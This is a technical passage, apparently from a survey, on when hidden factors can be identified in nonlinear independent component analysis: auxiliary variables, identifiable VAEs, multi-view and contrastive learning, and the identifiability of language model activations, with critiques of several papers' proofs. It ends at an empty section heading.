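The log-density of factor i given u is qᵢ(sᵢ, u). For n factors, the first and second derivatives of each qᵢ with respect to sᵢ form a list of 2n numbers at each point s and value of u. The assumption of variability is that for every s there are 2n + 1 values of u, labelled u₀ to u₂ₙ, such that subtracting the list for u₀ from each of the lists for u₁ to u₂ₙ gives 2n linearly independent lists. With ten factors, this requires 21 values of u, which give 20 difference lists, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

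The proof shows where the number comes from. Let y = h(x) be the recovered factors and let v be the map that turns them into the true ones, s = v(y). Setting the classifier's log-odds equal to the difference of log-densities gives

Σᵢ ψᵢ(yᵢ, u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(vᵢ(y), u) − log p(v(y)),

where p is the density of the factors over all values of u together. Now differentiate by one coordinate yⱼ and then by a different one yₖ. The left side becomes zero, because each of its terms depends on a single coordinate, and this leaves

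Σᵢ [qᵢ″ · ∂ⱼvᵢ · ∂ₖvᵢ + qᵢ′ · ∂ⱼ∂ₖvᵢ] = c(y),

where c(y) does not depend on u. Subtracting the equation for u₀ from each of the other 2n removes c(y). What remains is 2n linear equations in 2n unknowns, namely the product ∂ⱼvᵢ · ∂ₖvᵢ and the second derivative ∂ⱼ∂ₖvᵢ for each factor i. The variability assumption makes zero the only solution. If every product ∂ⱼvᵢ · ∂ₖvᵢ is zero, no true factor depends on two recovered ones.

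This assumption fails in the three-segment example, and adding more segments does not help. The log-density of a factor there is −λs²/2 plus a constant, with first and second derivatives −λs and −λ. Changing λ changes both in the same proportion, so each factor supplies only one of the two directions of variation the proof requires. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that the assumption fails for every exponential family of order one, meaning every family in which u acts on a factor through a single term λ(u)q(s). A factor with only two values, the simplest way to model truth, always belongs to such a family, because u can change only how often each value occurs.

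For order one, the 2019 paper therefore proves only that the features equal the functions q(sᵢ) up to an unknown linear transformation. Time-contrastive learning already had this guarantee, which is why it needed linear ICA as a second step.

Families of order two or more generally satisfy the assumption if u changes their parameters independently. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that Gaussians whose mean and variance both change are still too simple, but this seems to be a slip. The two terms in that family, s² and s, have first and second derivatives (2s, 2) and (1, 0), which are never proportional, so the family meets the condition in their theorem.

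### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem and colleagues extended these results to variational autoencoders. Their identifiable variational autoencoder replaces the usual fixed distribution of the latent variables with a separate one learned for each value of u, and the latent variables are independent given u. Each factor's distribution belongs to an exponential family with k terms, so a model with n factors has nk parameters that depend on u.

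Their condition is that there are nk + 1 values of u for which the nk vectors of parameter differences, measured from the first value, are linearly independent. Two factors with k = 1 therefore need three values, and the three-segment example provides exactly three. A scalar u can satisfy the condition. For instance, if one factor's variance is u and the other's is u², then u = 1, 2 and 3 are enough. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) are not enough, because both log-density differences are then multiples of s₁² + s₂², which rotating the factors does not change.

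The proof again subtracts log-densities, this time for two models that fit the same data. It shows that the models' k-term statistics agree up to an invertible matrix and a shift. Further theorems show when that matrix can still mix different factors. The table gives their results for ten Gaussian factors.

| What u changes | k | Values of u needed | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | 1 | 11 | A linear mixing of the factors |
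| Variances only | 1 | 11 | Order, and a function of each factor |
| Means and variances | 2 | 21 | Order, and a function of each factor |

The second row is stronger than the 2019 result for order one because a square has a minimum. Suppose s₁² were the sum of a function of one recovered factor and a function of another. It would then reach its minimum only when both recovered factors took particular values. With two factors, that happens at a single point, but s₁² is at its minimum along the whole curve s₁ = 0, so only one of the two terms can vary.

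When only the means change, no such argument is available, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is real. If two Gaussian factors have variance one and means μ(u), rotating them gives two other independent Gaussian factors with variance one and rotated means. Both pairs fit the data at every value of u. Even with a perfect classifier and unlimited segments, the rotation problem of factor analysis remains. It disappears if the factors are not Gaussian, since linear ICA can then separate them within one segment.

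Unlike the contrastive methods, this model can have fewer factors than observed variables and can include noise. The proof first removes the noise by showing that if two models with the same independent noise give the same distribution of observations, and the noise's characteristic function is nonzero almost everywhere, then their noise-free distributions also agree. With noise, the guarantee applies to the distribution of the factors given an observation, not to their exact values.

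In a test with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed on the same data. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that the method converges to a correct solution with unlimited data, if training finds the optimum and the encoder can represent the exact distribution of the factors given an observation. Their own encoder was a Gaussian without covariances, which can generally only approximate that distribution. The published paper extended the theorem to discrete data, such as black-and-white pixels, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

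### Where the auxiliary variable comes from

Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest many choices for u, such as the position of a patch within an image, the sound that accompanies a picture, or the stimulus in a brain experiment. u could also be the data set a sentence came from or a second view of the same scene, both of which later sections discuss. Knowing u need not reveal the value of any factor. For example, we can't tell from the date where the lamp was, and the date is useful only because the distribution of the lamp's position differed between days.

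But u cannot be computed from x. If x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and u = x₁, then given u, the first factor equals u − s₂, so the factors are completely dependent. Sorting photographs into bright and dark by their pixels and using the two piles as u has the same defect. In general, if a u computed from x worked, it would identify the factors from x alone, which would contradict Darmois's result.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that f be the same for every u. If the camera moved between Monday and Tuesday, the two Jacobians differ and do not cancel. A classifier will use any difference between segments, whether or not it comes from the factors. Hyvärinen and Morioka encountered this problem in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from nine resting volunteers. A network trained to tell apart all segments from all sessions mainly learned artificial differences between the sessions. They therefore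 gave each session and subject a separate classifier on top of shared features, so that the network was trained to tell apart only segments from the same session. The features learned from this resting data later helped to classify what the subjects were seeing, hearing or feeling, and worked better than features from the other methods tested. This is evidence that the features are useful, but it doesn't show that they match the true factors of these recordings, which are unknown.

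A factor whose distribution does not change with u drops out of the subtraction. If three of ten factors change with u in sufficiently different ways, time-contrastive learning with three features can recover those three and ignores the rest. This is useful for reducing the number of dimensions, but the method cannot recover a particular factor that u does not affect.

Auxiliary variables make the nonlinear ICA model testable, as the linear ICA model already is. A single function must produce independent outputs at every value of u, and for most data no such function exists. If the outputs are dependent at some values of u, that is evidence against the model, provided that training worked.

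### Factors that depend on each other

Independence given u is weaker than independence. Temperature and ice cream sales both rise in summer, but they might be independent among days in the same week of the year. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) constructs two signals that follow a common variable and form a heart when plotted against each other. After linear mixing, linear ICA returned a tilted heart, and an identifiable variational autoencoder did not recover the shape.

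Liu's remedy is to give each signal its own auxiliary variable, made up of that signal's values at all other times. The signals are then identifiable if they depend on these values in sufficiently different ways. However, for signals with positive densities, the required condition amounts to complete independence of the signals as whole sequences, so it does not cover factors that influence each other.

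The subtraction argument itself allows some dependence of that kind. Anything in the log-density that depends on s but not on u cancels along with the Jacobian, so the model can be

log p(s|u) = log μ(s) + Σᵢ λᵢ(u)qᵢ(sᵢ) − log Z(u),

where μ may tie the factors together in any fixed way. Factors of this kind are known as independently modulated components. In the three-segment example, one could add the same term, −0.2s₁s₂, to the log-density in every segment. The factors would then be correlated, but the differences would still be 0.375s₁² and 0.375s₂² plus constants.

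The last step changes because linear ICA assumes independent factors, so it can no longer undo a linear mixing of the squares. The argument from the minimum of a square still works because it needs only the linear relation. However, u must not change the term that links the factors. If the coefficient of s₁s₂ were −0.2 in one segment and 0.2 in another, the difference between the segments would contain 0.4s₁s₂, which is not a sum of separate functions of the two factors.

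### Weak changes and limited data

The theorems require the changes to be varied, but not large. In the three-segment example, replacing the variance of 4 with 1.1 still satisfies every condition, and the log-ratios become 0.045s₁² and 0.045s₂² plus constants. The smaller change makes recovery much harder when data is limited, though it makes no difference with unlimited data. An observation from a changed segment now provides, on average, about 340 times less evidence that it came from that segment rather than segment 1, so a network can easily mistake chance patterns for the signal.

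Strong changes can cause a different failure. Khemakhem and colleagues made data in which the mean of one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately without separating the factors, because accurate classification did not require learning the exact log-densities on which the proof depends. High classification accuracy is therefore a poor sign that the features are right. The method Khemakhem and colleagues proposed, which fits the whole distribution of x given u, still recovered the factors.

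Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, made the first attempt to determine how much data generalised contrastive learning needs. They conclude that the method separates the factors to a reasonable extent with finite data and improves as the sample grows. They also describe a trade-off in network size, since a larger network can approximate the right function more closely but needs more data to learn it.

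They measure success by the size of the second derivatives ∂ⱼ∂ₖvᵢ of the map from recovered to true factors. They argue that the factors are separate if all of these are zero, which is not correct as stated. If s₁ = y₁ + y₂ and s₂ = y₁ − y₂, every such derivative is zero but the factors are still mixed. The proof for unlimited data uses the products ∂ⱼvᵢ · ∂ₖvᵢ to rule out this kind of linear mixing, which a bound on the second derivatives alone does not do.

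*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) claims a complete answer to how many samples are needed: the number, N, grows in proportion to n/(ε²Δ), where n is the number of factors, ε is one minus the average correlation with the true factors, and Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the factors' distributions at two values of u. The proofs do not support this. The derivation of the upper bound reaches an inequality with a term proportional to √(n/N), then drops that term from the result. With the term kept, halving ε takes sixteen times as many samples, rather than the four times the claimed rate implies.

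The lower bound fails for another reason. Its argument relies on the difficulty of guessing a hidden pattern of signs, but the paper's error measure uses absolute correlations, which ignore signs. The factors in that argument are also Gaussian, and only their means change. Their Δ is positive, but Khemakhem and colleagues' result implies that no amount of data can separate them, so a positive Δ cannot be enough to recover the factors at any finite sample size.

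Jiang's experiments do not support the formula. Under the formula, going from 500 to 10,000 samples should have cut the error by 78 per cent, but in the best of nine reported training configurations the fitted trend fell by less than half a per cent. Jiang attributes the gap to imperfect training. But Jiang also reports that 5,000 samples are enough for an error of 0.10 with ten factors and Δ = 1 in one experiment, and reports errors between 0.53 and 0.65 in another with the same sample size, number of factors and Δ. The paper's practical rule of 500n/Δ samples for an error of 0.10 is not safe to use. It is better to simulate data with a known mixing and changes about as strong as those expected in the real data, and see how many samples the method needs.

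## Several views: recovery from what observations share

A second observation of the same scene can serve as the auxiliary variable. Suppose two cameras photograph the lamp at the same moment. Each photograph gives information about the hidden factors behind the other, much as the date did in the studio example. Observations that share latent factors are called views of those factors, and knowing which views belong together can replace labels. How much we can recover about the factors from these pairs depends on what the two views share.

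| What the two views share | Must the factors be independent? | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| All factors, with separate noise on each | Yes | Each factor, if one view is free of noise |
| A subset that varies from pair to pair | Yes | Each factor, if the subsets vary enough |
| The same subset in every pair | No | That subset as a block |

### Two recordings of the same factors

In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) study two recordings of the same n independent factors, x₁ = f₁(s) and x₂ = f₂(s), where f₁ and f₂ are unknown smooth invertible mixing functions. The recordings are like a Rosetta Stone with only two texts, neither of which anyone can read. The actual stone carried one decree in three scripts, one of which scholars could already read.

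Without noise, the second recording does not help identify the factors. Since x₂ is a function of x₁, the pair contains no more information than x₁ alone. Some maps m, such as those in the 2019 impossibility theorem, entangle the factors but preserve their distribution. For any such m, the factors m(s), mixed by f₁∘m⁻¹ and f₂∘m⁻¹, produce exactly the same pairs as s mixed by f₁ and f₂.

Gresele and colleagues therefore let noise disturb each factor separately before the second mixing. The second view becomes x₂ = f₂(t), where tᵢ = gᵢ(sᵢ, nᵢ) depends only on factor i and its own noise. An entangling map is now generally detectable, because it also mixes the noise of different factors.

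Generalised contrastive learning then applies, with x₂ as the auxiliary variable. A classifier learns to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones, and its log-odds converge to

log p(x₂|x₁) − log p(x₂) = Σᵢ [log p(tᵢ|sᵢ) − log p(tᵢ)].

The Jacobian of the second mixing cancels, as before. The theorem also needs a version of the variability assumption, which Gresele and colleagues call "sufficiently distinct views" and which requires the distribution of the noisy factors to vary enough with the true factors. The classifier's features of x₁ then recover the factors component-wise.

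Gaussian noise can violate this assumption. If two standard Gaussian factors each receive Gaussian noise of the same variance, rotating the factors and the noise together gives another valid solution. Logistic noise, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, satisfies the assumption.

If both views are noisy, the method undoes the mixing but recovers each factor only together with the noise in that view. This error vanishes as the noise shrinks. Gresele and colleagues also show that an unlimited number of views with additive noise can determine the factors up to scale and shift, roughly by averaging the noise away. One of their conditions, that the estimated noise does not depend on the factors, cannot be checked directly, but they conjecture that a checkable condition could replace it. They suggest brain imaging as an application, where many people respond to the same stimulus but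 each brain encodes the response differently.

### Pairs in which some factors change

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) models pairs of related images, such as two nearby video frames of a robot arm in which some joints have moved and others have not. A mixing function produces the first image from d independent factors. A random set S of the factors then stays fixed, the other k are redrawn, and the same function produces the second image. The observer sees the two images but not S.

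An earlier paper, *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), had pointed out that it may be easier to collect pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. Its guarantees required knowing which factor each pair shared, and Locatello and colleagues dropped this requirement. They prove component-wise recovery under these assumptions:

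- The factors are continuous, and the mixing is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse.
- The number k is the same for every pair, and the observer knows it.
- For every factor i, two independently drawn sets S and S′ have a positive probability of sharing i and nothing else.

The result depends mainly on the last assumption. For a given S, any solution that fits the data must have d − k coordinates that do not change between the two images. Those coordinates cannot depend on a factor outside S, because redrawing that factor would change them. If S and S′ share only factor i, the coordinate that stays unchanged for both sets can depend only on i.

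Read literally, this assumption excludes very sparse changes. If only one of ten factors changes in each pair, any two shared sets have at least eight factors in common. But nine different shared sets can have only one factor in common, and the same argument then applies to all nine together.

In practice k is unknown and varies. Locatello and colleagues propose Ada-GVAE, a variational autoencoder that encodes both images and compares the two resulting distributions for each latent variable. It treats a variable as shared if the divergence between its two distributions is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest divergences for that image pair. It then replaces the two distributions with their average, so that a shared variable can take only one value per pair. Locatello and colleagues give no formal guarantee for this rule on arbitrary data.

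They trained 6,000 models on pairs from five data sets, one of which contains real photographs of a robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The models trained on pairs were clearly better disentangled. They remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to choose the best unsupervised models. Ada-GVAE worked best when few factors changed. A related method that takes the changed factor as given did worse when more factors had changed than were specified.

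The reconstruction loss on pairs could also be used to choose a model without labels. In the 2019 study of single images, no measure computed without labels had worked for this, probably because an entangled model can reconstruct single images perfectly but cannot keep the right number of coordinates fixed across pairs.

The next section considers sparse shifts of this kind in language model activations.

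### A block that every pair shares

Data augmentation produces a different kind of pair. An engineer crops a photograph or distorts its colours, and trains a network to give both versions similar outputs. Some factors, such as the type of object, are supposed never to change, so a method cannot exploit differences between pairs in which factors are shared.

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call the factors that always stay the same content and the others style. Content factors may depend on each other in any way and may influence style. The mixing must be smooth and invertible, the factors must have a positive density almost everywhere, and each style factor must have some chance of changing to any nearby value. The theorem concerns a smooth encoder g that turns an image x into as many numbers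 between 0 and 1 as there are content factors. If g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the augmented image and H is the entropy of the encoder's output, then g recovers the content as a block.

To see why the objective needs both terms, suppose one content factor c and one style factor s are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the augmentation redraws s. The entropy of an output on this interval is at most 0, and only a uniform output reaches that maximum.

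| Encoder output | Mean squared distance between views | Entropy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every image | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| c/2 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| s | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Rank of c + s | 0.085 | 0 | 0.085 |

The objective selects the content c among these five only because it contains both terms. With the distance alone, a constant output would be as good as c, and with the entropy alone, so would style or a mixture of style and content.

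This time the Darmois construction helps to prove the general result. It turns the content factors into independent uniform variables, so some encoder always reaches the objective's lowest possible value, 0. Any encoder that reaches 0 must produce outputs that match perfectly across views and are uniformly distributed. Perfect matching rules out any dependence on style, and uniformity ensures that the encoder keeps all of the content.

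The last step relies on smoothness. The function |2c − 1| folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length. Its output is uniform and does not depend on style, but it gives 0.4 for both c = 0.3 and c = 0.7. The theorem excludes this function because it has a kink at 0.5, but many common neural networks are built from functions with kinks and could represent it exactly.

Contrastive learning approximates this objective. It rewards a network for giving similar outputs to the two views of one image and different outputs to different images. With very many comparison images, the second reward estimates the entropy. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) also analyses contrastive learning with tools from nonlinear ICA, and its model covers both augmented images and natural pairs, such as two modalities of one scene.

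Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with five content and five style factors. A regression on the learned representation explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variance in content in every setting. For style, it explained about 7 per cent when all the factors were independent and 80 per cent when style depended on content. The 80 per cent figure is consistent with the theorem, because content then predicts much of the style.

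If the representation has fewer dimensions than there are content factors, the encoder learns some mixture of them. If it has more, the encoder fills the spare dimensions with style, because this raises the entropy.

They also trained encoders on computer-drawn images of seven types of object. When they made pairs by changing the style factors directly and redrawing the image, a classifier could always read the type of object from the representation. With ordinary augmentations the results depended heavily on the choice:

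| Augmentation | Accuracy for object type |
|---|---|
| Colour distortion only | 42% |
| Small crops only | 14% |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% |

Guessing among seven types would be right 14 per cent of the time. Both images in every pair showed the same type of object and the same background colour, but with crops as the only augmentation, the encoder learned the background colour. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that augmentations add variation of their own and change several factors in a correlated way, both of which violate the theorem's assumptions. An encoder can then match the views by a shortcut and ignore the factor the engineer wanted it to learn.

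### Images with captions

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to two modalities with different mixing functions, such as images and their captions. Each modality also has private factors that the other lacks, such as the background in an image or the phrasing of a sentence. With one encoder per modality, the same two-part objective recovers the shared content as a block.

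In simulations by Daunhawer and colleagues, a regression on the representation explained at least 95 per cent of the variance in content and none of the variance in the private factors. They then paired computer-drawn scenes with captions that always gave the object's shape and position correctly. The encoders captured both, provided the representation had at least three or four dimensions, and mostly discarded the private factors of the images. But 48 to 80 per cent of the time, a classifier could still identify from the representation which of five types of phrasing a caption used. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors. A true-or-false factor would violate the same assumption.

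Real captions also leave things out and get things wrong. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a large video data set in which more than half of the clip-caption pairs were mismatched. In the paper's example, the caption for a picture of a large black cat calls it a red cat. If captions never mention size and sometimes get colour wrong, the recovered block contains only shape.

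The proof excludes any factor that a caption could misstate, even if the chance is small. With finite samples, however, Daunhawer and colleagues found that encoders with spare dimensions also learn factors that the two views share only imperfectly. Cai and colleagues point out that leaving a factor out of the captions can be a useful way to keep it out of the representation.

Their guarantee is weaker than block identifiability in that the map from the recovered factors to the representation is invertible only locally, around almost every point. This would permit a fold like |2c − 1|. They also note that the contrastive loss engineers minimise in practice need not have the same minimisers as the objective in the theorems.

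### Recovering colour by intersection

A single kind of pair yields a single block, and adding other kinds of pairs can divide that block. Suppose each photograph shows one object whose colour, shape and position each vary along a numerical scale. If the two photographs in every pair share colour and shape but differ in position, an encoder trained on these pairs recovers colour and shape as a block, for instance as (colour + shape, colour − shape).

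If colour and shape both stay the same within every pair, their sum and difference do too, so more pairs of this kind will never separate colour from shape.

In a second collection, the photographs share colour and position but differ in shape. A second encoder might return (colour + position, position). The table shows the outputs of both encoders for three photographs.

| Colour, shape, position | First encoder (a₁, a₂) | Second encoder (b₁, b₂) | (a₁ + a₂)/2 | b₁ − b₂ |
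|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | (0.7, −0.3) | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | (1.1, 0.1) | (1.5, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last two columns agree for every photograph, and both equal the colour. An observer can find these columns without knowing the formulas by treating the two encoders' outputs as two new views and running the matching procedure again. If every combination of colour, shape and position can occur, a function of colour and shape can equal a function of colour and position only if both depend on colour alone.

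One can also pool the two collections and train a single encoder with one output. Position changes in some pairs and shape in others, so both now count as style, and only colour remains as content.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, prove the general result. They allow any number of views, each produced by its own smooth invertible function of some of the factors, and the factors may depend on each other. For every set of two or more views, the factors common to all of them are identifiable as a block. A single encoder per view is enough to recover all the blocks that involve it. Three rules then give further blocks:

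- The intersection of two recovered blocks is always recoverable.
- What remains of a block after removing the intersection is recoverable if it is independent of the intersection.
- The union of two blocks is recoverable if the intersection and both remainders are mutually independent.

In the example, the second rule also recovers shape and position if each is independent of colour. Without independence, the rules recover only what stays the same. This matters for contrast pairs, where the question stays the same and the truth of the answer changes.

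Yao and colleagues compared their method with Ada-GVAE on pairs of images in which a random subset of factors had changed. On complex pictures of a robot arm, their method had a disentanglement score of 0.42 and Ada-GVAE had 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. On computer-drawn scenes, the scores were 0.30 and 0.09. Yao and colleagues suspect that their method did better because it does not have to reconstruct the images. All four scores are far from 1, although both methods have a proof that the factors are recoverable in principle.

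### A factor that always travels with colour

Suppose the objects also differ in gloss, and gloss stays the same in exactly the pairs where colour does. Pairs in the first collection then share colour, gloss and shape, and pairs in the second share colour, gloss and position. The intersection of these two sets of factors contains both colour and gloss.

The three rules cannot separate colour from gloss if no pair of observations keeps one and changes the other. Every recovered block then contains both factors or neither, and so do the intersections, remainders and unions of such blocks. Replacing colour and gloss with their sum and difference would leave every pair as it was. The two factors can be inseparable in this way even when they are uncorrelated, for example when red objects are glossy or matt equally often.

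Training would not reveal the problem. An observer who expects only colour in the intersection will give the encoder one output. That output can be colour, gloss or a mixture of the two, since each can match perfectly across the pairs and have the highest possible entropy. The remedy is a third collection of pairs in which colour stays the same and gloss changes, or the reverse. The theory allows such pairs to be rare, but someone has to suspect that gloss matters before deciding to collect them.

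The same limit appears in the example Yao and colleagues use to illustrate their theorems. It has six factors and four views, and two of the factors influence all four views. If all the factors are independent, the rules can isolate each of the other four, but they still cannot separate these two.

### Dividing a shared block by other means

In the medical example from *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, 2026), a brain scan and a blood test both reflect inflammation, and each also reflects its own private factors. The method first recovers, as a block, the factors that each group of modalities shares. This step allows shared factors to influence private ones, but not the reverse. The method then tries to separate the factors inside each block with assumptions about how they cause each other.

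They then prove component-wise recovery under two more conditions. First, the network of causal links must be sparse in a particular sense. Second, each modality must have another with which it has no overlap, even through the modalities that each shares factors with. A data set in which every modality reflects one common factor fails the second condition.

Benhamza and colleagues also present it as an advance that their mixing functions need not be bijective, because images have far more pixels than factors. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, since von Kügelgen and colleagues already allowed more observed variables than factors by requiring the mixing to be invertible only on the images it can produce.

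A different approach builds on canonical correlation analysis, a classical method that looks for the functions of two views that correlate most strongly. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) proves that, for suitable distributions of the factors, a version for several views recovers the subspaces in which all the views are correlated. This is stronger than block identifiability because it rules out arbitrary curved transformations of the block. But it does not identify individual axes within a subspace, so colour and gloss could still be mixed.

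### A test on a real instrument

Most of the experiments so far used data that fit the theorems by design. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. They controlled five factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. They ran the method of Yao and colleagues on 60,000 observations with four views: the camera image, a set of light and current readings, and one angle sensor for each filter. They also specified which parts of the representations the views should share.

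The method recovered the three colours from the images and the light readings, which share them. This was partly surprising, because different colour settings can give similar light readings, which violates the theorem's assumption of invertibility. The method failed with the images and either angle sensor, which share one angle, although this problem looks easier because the sensor's reading is almost linear in the angle. The sensor's encoder learned the angle, but the image encoder did not.

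The angles were recoverable from the images, because a network of the same design learned to predict them when Gamella and colleagues supplied labels. But an image's overall brightness depends mainly on the difference between the two angles, and the individual angles show only in a halo of reflections around the edge. Replacing the photographs with noise-free simulated images helped little, so camera noise was not the main obstacle. Gamella and colleagues suspect that a network trained without labels has trouble finding such a signal, though they cannot rule out that a different architecture or more data would have worked.

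## What the theory says about language model activations

Unlike photographs, a language model's activations are a product of training, so two separately trained models might make identical predictions but have different activations. If so, a direction found in one model may be an accident of that training run.

### Two models with the same predictions

A language model turns its final activation into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Let f(x) be the final activation after a text x, and let g(y) be the vector that the model stores for a possible next token y. The probability of y is

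p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every text. Roeder and colleagues compare the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. Their ratio does not involve Z(x), much as the Jacobian dropped out in time-contrastive learning, and taking logarithms gives

f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

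If the activations have d dimensions, d pairs of tokens give d linear equations for f′(x). The diversity condition requires the d difference vectors to be linearly independent in each model. Solving the equations then gives f′(x) = Mf(x), where M is an invertible matrix that depends on the token vectors but not on the text.

For example, suppose two models with two-dimensional activations choose between "yes", "no" and "maybe". In the first model, subtracting the vector for "maybe" from the vectors for "yes" and "no" gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, it gives (1, 1) and (1, −1).

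| Text | First model's activation | Second model's activation | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Switching from one text to the other changes one coordinate in the first model and both in the second, even though the two models make identical predictions. So next-token training can determine the final activations up to a linear map, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

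The diversity condition needs at least d + 1 tokens, where d is the dimension of the activations, and real vocabularies are much larger than that. Roeder and colleagues argue that randomly initialised token vectors almost never violate the condition. If the vectors did violate it, some direction in the activations would add the same amount to every token's score, which the softmax cancels. A model could then store anything in that direction, including a nonlinear function of the text, without changing its predictions.

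*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and lets the two models have different numbers of dimensions. It proves that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their activations that affect the predictions. The remaining parts are unconstrained.

Roeder and colleagues compared the four published sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear alignment, activations from different sizes were more strongly correlated at the final layer than at three earlier layers. The researchers expected this, although their theorem does not strictly cover models of different sizes.

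The premise of identical predictions never holds exactly in practice. Marconato and colleagues point out that a fixed number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can represent. A softmax also never gives a token zero probability, although many strings of tokens never occur in real text. The theorem assumes that both models use the same vocabulary, but models from different developers usually don't.

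The proof also doesn't extend to models whose predictions are only nearly identical, because it uses logarithms of probabilities, and for rare tokens these can differ greatly with almost no effect on the training loss. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and another one in a trillion, the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but this adds less than a hundred-millionth to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that a small divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar final activations.

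### Where concepts come in

The linear representation hypothesis states, in its simplest form, that z = Ac, where z is an activation, c lists the values of the concepts, and each column of A is the vector for one concept. This is a separate assumption, because linear identifiability does not by itself imply that activations represent any concept.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of evidence that language models represent concepts linearly. The vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen". Adding a fixed vector to an activation, called steering, can change one property of what the model writes. Linear probes can detect properties of a text from the model's activations, such as whether it is in French.

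Marconato and colleagues examine whether these regularities are peculiar to the models that researchers have studied. They prove that one version of the hypothesis holds either for all models with the same predictions or for none of them. In this version, if a question such as "Is the text written in English?" is appended to a text, the activation after the question is a linear function of the activation before it, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. A linear probe on the earlier activation can then predict the model's answer. The proof requires that the property involve only the parts of the activations that affect predictions.

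The theorem does not explain why any model has the property, or why researchers keep finding parallel vectors in plots of whole activations, including parts that the predictions do not constrain. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent models over others.

Liu and colleagues try to derive the hypothesis from a model of text. In their model, discrete hidden concepts c generate both the context x and the next token y, which are independent given c. For any combination of concept values, Bayes' rule gives

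log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y).

They average this over c, weighting each combination by its probability given y, and subtract the result for one token from the result for another. The left side then becomes the linear function of f(x) from the earlier proof. If the last term is negligible, solving for f(x) gives

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c|x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values. On this account an activation records how strongly the context supports each combination, which is different from recording the concepts' values. A text that is 99 per cent likely to be English would differ from an evenly balanced one by 4.6 in log-odds, even if both turned out to be English.

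This is weaker than recovering the concepts up to a linear map. Twenty binary concepts have more than a million combinations, while an activation has only thousands of entries, so A is generally not invertible.

The conditions for neglecting the last term are also stronger than they look. One is that the concepts have almost the same probabilities given any of the tokens used in the proof. If this were true of "Paris" and "banana", the context could hardly affect which was more likely to come next, except through very rare combinations of concepts, so the activations would have little to encode.

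### Earlier layers

Most research on concepts in language models uses earlier layers, where the softmax argument does not apply because the layers that follow are not linear. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate result for these earlier layers. The result assumes that two networks compute the same outputs, and that the layers after the one being studied stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Distances between activations are then close to distances between outputs, so they are nearly equal in the two networks. The two sets of activations therefore differ by little more than a rotation, a reflection and a shift.

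The error in this result is at most a constant times √(2L + L²), which falls slowly as the distortion L shrinks. The square root is 0.46 when L is 0.1 and 0.14 when L is 0.01.

The condition is hard for language models to meet because very different texts can have the same next token, and the later layers then have to bring distant activations close together. Nelson and colleagues concede that the condition is difficult to test, but they cite evidence that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. They controlled the distortion only in small autoencoders for images of handwritten digits, where less distortion went with closer agreement between training runs, as the theorem predicts.

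### Independent component analysis on activations

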